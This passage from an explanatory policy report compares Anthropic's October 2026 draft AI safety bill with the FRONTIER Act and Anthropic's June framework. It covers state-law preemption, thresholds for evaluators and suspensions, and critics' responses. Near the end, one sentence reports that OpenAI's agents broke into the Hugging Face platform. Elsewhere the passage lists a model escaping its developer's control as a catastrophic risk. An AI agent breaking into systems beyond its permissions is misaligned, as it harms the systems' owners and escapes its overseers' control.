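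Anthropic was less definite about how to block a dangerous model. In its main option, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required document, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court and forbid it to rely on its own assessment of the risk. If the agency couldn't rely on its own assessment, a lenient evaluator could leave it with no grounds to act.

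### The preemption clause

The framework would allow Congress to preempt state AI laws only after enacting a "rigorous federal regime" that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Until then, states should keep full authority to legislate. The transparency standard that Amodei had offered to accept a year earlier would not meet this requirement.

Anthropic argues that if Congress passes a strong enough law, it should displace state law only for the functions it expressly takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. A federal law on these matters would leave a state's rules on child safety or consumer protection in place. This is essentially the matching principle Bullock defended in 2025.

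The clause also rules out implied preemption outside those functions. A court could not conclude that Congress had occupied the whole field of AI regulation, and would have to resolve ambiguities in favour of the states.

Outside the occupied functions, people would keep their claims under state statutes and the common law, the judge-made law that covers most negligence suits. Compliance with the federal rules would not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption that it was not liable. If a model passed its evaluation and then helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue the developer, and the evaluation would not by itself defeat the claim. Anthropic could face such suits too, so this part of the clause is hard to explain as an attempt to burden rivals.

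The test of strength is the least clear. In its summary, Anthropic asks for a law "at least as strong as" the framework, and the framework refers to its "strongest measures". But the framework also presents the blocking powers as options and says that lawmakers could begin with a lighter version. Read literally, Anthropic's wording means a lighter version would not be enough to justify preemption, though Anthropic could still argue that it would.

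The Great American AI Act did not meet Anthropic's conditions for preemption, however they are read. It kept common-law claims, but it preempted state laws on subjects it did not regulate and gave the government no clear power to stop a model's release. Anthropic called for blocking powers beyond those in "existing proposals in Congress" but did not name the draft.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, credits researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill.

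The biggest change was to preemption, which in the June draft covered state laws on the development of any AI model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. California's training data law would probably survive because it does not concern catastrophic risk. The state's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three areas.

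This is close to the exchange Bullock had called reasonable and to the scope Anthropic had asked for. But the sponsors also removed the three-year limit, making the preemption permanent. It would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks, so there might be no law requiring one during that year. Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar complaint about the audits, predicting that the market for evaluators would take years to set up.

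The bill's definitions leave another gap. The federal duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that few known models had reached, but the preemption clause protects anyone who builds an AI model. A state therefore could not require a developer below the threshold to disclose catastrophic risks, even though the federal law would not require it either. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, whereas Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less computing power over time. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the bill counts later fine-tuning towards the operations total.

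The sponsors also split developers into tiers. All large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

Unlike the June draft, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison. In some ways this goes further than Anthropic's main option, since the Secretary could act on the government's own assessment and could stop work inside a company. But the risk must be imminent, and Americans for Responsible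 Innovation objected that developers would still decide whether to release a model that posed a serious but less immediate threat.

These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder for the government to repeat what it did to Fable 5, which would obviously benefit Anthropic.

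The bill fits less well with Anthropic's wish to preserve state claims. It would protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue an evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The immunity does not cover developers, so it does not directly violate Anthropic's rule about compliance, but it would give evaluators one less reason to be careful.

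Anthropic does not appear to have publicly endorsed or opposed either House text. By Anthropic's own tests, the FRONTIER Act was a large improvement on the June draft, but it fell short of the Advanced AI Framework because its computing threshold was higher and its audit duty was narrower.

### Pressure outside Congress

Anthropic kept supporting state laws while it waited for Congress. Amodei listed Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in May, among the bills the company had helped pass. Anthropic also backed a bill in Massachusetts, Trahan's state. Every such law puts more pressure on developers to accept a federal standard.

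Anthropic also spent money on elections, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a campaign group that supports AI safeguards and opposes preemption without stronger federal protections. It said opponents of such safeguards were already spending heavily. One of the group's leaders, Brad Carson, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation and was among the most prominent critics of the June draft, calling its preemption a "generational mistake". Amodei thanked Carson for comments on his essay, but Anthropic took no public position on the draft.

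In his essay, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for the new proposals. Anthropic increased its lobbying spending, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Among its rivals, Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, Google $3.57 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, a record for OpenAI.

OpenAI was also trying to get uniform rules without Congress by encouraging states to copy one another's laws. This had partly happened already, since Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. If enough states followed, developers would have something close to a national rulebook without any state giving up power. But states could still depart from the common text, and Illinois had already added audits.

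## Anthropic's own draft bill of October 2026

While the FRONTIER Act was pending in the House, Anthropic was showing congressional offices its own draft bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft and published it on 16 October 2026. Over the next few days, AI safety advocates attacked the draft, saying it would make a dangerous model hard to stop while overriding the main state laws on frontier developers.

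The 37-page text was unfinished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the findings section was empty, penalties and time limits were blank or in brackets, and Anthropic's name appeared nowhere. But the company confirmed that the draft was genuine. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a spokesperson told Politico that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", the company's June policy proposal.

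### Evaluators, thresholds and the court petition

The draft covers developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, including later fine-tuning, and uses a revenue test of $500 million to identify the largest companies. Its computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, so it would cover models that all three exclude. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

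Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the developers and their models every 180 days. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The payment rule would stop a developer from paying for a particular result, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again in six months would still have a reason to be lenient. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that evaluators could also certify their own qualifications. Bullock, who had made a similar complaint about Illinois's audits, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had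 worried about this in June, when it suggested that the government rate evaluators. But under its draft, the Commerce Department could not set standards for them.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

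Anthropic took the two figures from California law, where SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a developer must assess and write about. Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may stop a model, and also requires the risk to be imminent. A high threshold does more harm when it limits the power to stop a model, because there may be little time for a court case once a disaster on that scale is imminent.

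The Commerce Department would also have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, so a judge with no technical training would have to reach an independent view of the evidence. The judge would have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public.

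Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that the bill does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since the department would have to prove an imminent catastrophe to win. But the draft's wording could help the developer in a close case.

### The preemption clause

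Under Anthropic's draft, states could not impose their own rules on AI developers in three areas: public disclosure of safety risks, evaluation by outside bodies, and reporting of critical incidents. The FRONTIER Act covers the same areas. Hashim lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the draft would displace.

States would keep their laws on privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they would also keep laws on child safety and civil rights. Anthropic added that state whistleblower laws and common-law liability would remain in force. California would therefore probably keep SB 53's protections for safety staff but lose its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois would lose its audits.

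Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Even if California's attorney general had evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a California court could not order the developer to withdraw it on that ground. Only the federal court in Washington could do so, and only at the Commerce Department's request. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make such an order harder to get than under existing law.

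This bar would matter most for laws that states have not yet written. Rijo's outlet reported that California's governor had set a 16 November deadline for a study of a "kill switch" for frontier AI.

### The draft against Anthropic's June terms

In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should preempt state law only if it passed a law at least as strong as the Advanced AI Framework. The draft meets that standard in some respects. It has the framework's computing threshold and requires regular outside evaluation. Hashim, otherwise a harsh critic, concedes that the draft has good security provisions and deals better than the FRONTIER Act with containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

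The draft fell short of the framework on blocking dangerous models. The framework's main option would have let an agency block a model over missing documents, poor access for evaluators or a significant risk of catastrophe. Under the draft, none of these would be enough without an imminent risk. The framework mentioned court approval as an optional safeguard, so Anthropic could say that the draft stayed within its proposal. But Anthropic had asked for a federal law that matched the framework's "strongest measures", and the draft's blocking power did not match them. The draft left the penalties blank, so it is unclear whether they would have risen with a company's revenue, as the framework required.

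Anthropic's second test was that federal law should displace state law only for the functions it takes over. The draft passes for disclosure and incident reports but does worse on evaluators, because it would override state rules about them while preventing the Commerce Department from writing any. Illinois would lose less than this suggests, since its developers also choose and pay their own auditors, but it could not tighten the system later.

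The bar on state suspensions is harder to judge. The draft lets a federal court suspend models, so federal law does literally take over that function, but the court could act only on imminent risks. If the bar covers all catastrophic risks, as Hashim's account implies, neither the states nor the court could suspend a model whose danger was serious but not imminent.

It is also unclear whether the clause would protect developers too small to have federal duties. The FRONTIER Act has this gap, and Anthropic's lower computing threshold would at least narrow it.

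Anthropic also wanted courts to resolve ambiguities in favour of the states, and it says the draft provides for this. Its June terms went further and ruled out implied preemption outside the functions that Congress took over. The company did not address that point when it publicly defended the draft.

The bill only partly passes the test on liability. Victims could still sue a developer under the common law, and Anthropic said the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds would not absolve companies of liability. But people who feared a catastrophe could not ask a state court to suspend the model to prevent it. For risks on this scale, the right to sue for damages afterwards is a poor substitute. It is unclear whether a favourable evaluation would help a developer in court.

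Finally, Anthropic had insisted that states keep their powers until Congress enacted federal rules. The draft would enact the rules and the preemption together, so it was not a moratorium. But it left the time limits blank, so state duties might have ended months before the federal ones began.

### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
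| Outside review | Every 180 days | Yearly audit of compliance; licensed evaluators judge safeguards only at the very largest developers |
| Evaluators' qualifications | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Federal licence to judge safeguards |
| Who can suspend a model | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department petitions | The Commerce Secretary |
| Risk needed | Imminent; over $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured | Imminent catastrophic risk |
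| First suspension | 45 days | 45 days |
| State suspensions on catastrophic-risk grounds | Barred | No specific bar |

Hashim calls Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It is much weaker on licensing, but it would cover more models and have evaluators examine them more often. The emergency powers are also more alike than this criticism suggests. Both bills require an imminent risk and would restrict other federal officials' power to suspend a model. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary take a model down before a judge had heard the case, while Anthropic's draft would leave it in use until a judge ordered otherwise.

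Anthropic's draft was also harder to update. The Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, and with state laws preempted, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim finds this indefensible because Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might arrive in 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, did not reject preemption outright, but said Congress should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time" in return.

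Purser's point is especially hard for Anthropic to answer because in 2025 the company itself wanted regulators to be able to update California's rules.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics on X. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see how the Advanced AI Framework could look as a bill, so Anthropic had put its ideas into legislative language and shared them with a few offices. The draft did not include everything the company wanted, he said, and some ideas, such as those in an essay by Amodei on slowing AI development, were too new to put into law.

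He also conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Anthropic wanted to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. This answers two of the main objections to the clause, though letting states require a shutdown mechanism is different from letting them order its use.

Cimino defended the basic trade, writing that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety law only with "a very strong federal standard". That description is generous, since in June 2025 Amodei had been willing to give up state disclosure laws in exchange for a federal one.

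Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He accepted that a company need not put its ideal law into a draft bill, but argued that lawmakers would treat the draft as Anthropic's request. He thought the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard.

Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. Mowshowitz granted that they had always been a compromise between industry and people worried about AI, but thought events had weakened industry's case. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Politico noted that none of the incidents reported over the summer appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

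### Distrust of the government

Anthropic had reason to fear an official who could stop a model without a judge's approval. The June export controls kept two of the company's most advanced models off the market until 1 July. According to Bot Mutiny, Politico reported that the decision came out of "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and Anthropic's executives. The decision worried others in the industry too. Since the administration had already blacklisted Anthropic, the company could plausibly fear that officials would use an emergency power to punish it.

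Cimino made a milder version of this argument, saying that the power to halt a model was substantial and that Congress should guard against its abuse. He compared the court petition to the way officials handle urgent workplace dangers.

Hashim and Mowshowitz both recognised the motive but thought Anthropic had given it too much weight. Mowshowitz took the risk of abuse seriously and called the June action "terrible" and "ad hoc". But he argued that a mistake with a frontier model, unlike most workplace hazards, might be impossible to undo, and that even workplace safety officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the company. He would let the government take a model down first and give the developer a quick hearing afterwards.

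This seems the better design because it would leave the public exposed for less time, and a judge could still end an abusive suspension within days. People could die if a dangerous model is stopped too late, which is a more serious harm than a developer losing some revenue during an unjustified suspension.

Distrust of the executive also explains only part of the draft. The idea of court approval predates the withdrawal: Anthropic listed it as an option in the Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, two days before the government acted against its models. Fear of the Trump administration does not explain why the draft would leave California's courts unable to suspend a model, or why it would have a judge give no deference to an independent evaluator.

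The draft might not have prevented another order like the one in June. Politico reported that it would bar any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model, but Cimino said the blocking power would not replace export controls or other national security authorities. Both accounts could be right, because the June order restricted foreign nationals' access to the models and did not formally suspend them. In that case, the draft would have made emergency action against dangerous models harder without protecting Anthropic from the kind of order the government used in June.

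### The position in early December

Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill by early December. In his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation include risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. The last two go well beyond the October draft. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) said Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

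A week later, Amodei replied on X to a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support strong rules. According to the translation of his post in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the leaked draft as a seemingly complete bill and that its preemption provisions were too broad. He denied that the company had given up on stricter regulation and said it would support state and federal bills that fit its principles or try to amend them.

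Amodei also said that federal preemption should serve mainly as a floor rather than a ceiling. This is a larger concession than Cimino's promise of better wording. Under the June terms, a strong enough federal law could have stopped California from setting stricter rules on testing or incident reports. With a floor, California could keep stricter rules, but the rules would no longer be uniform nationwide. The word "mainly" leaves room for exceptions, and their size won't be clear until Anthropic publishes new language.

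The change also fit the political situation after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. Cimino had defended preemption as a way to win over reluctant members, but Democrats had already rejected some preemption proposals because they feared weakening the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December. Stanton (2026) described AI legislation as largely stalled in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Republican leaders showed no public sign of trying again to put preemption into the annual defense bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, had been negotiating a safety bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models, and in October Cantwell released her own framework for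 catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Any bill not enacted before the new Congress takes office in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Democratic majorities will decide which bills reach a vote, so Democrats will no longer need to offer preemption just to get a hearing. But Trump can veto what they pass, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans can still demand preemption in exchange for letting a bill become law.
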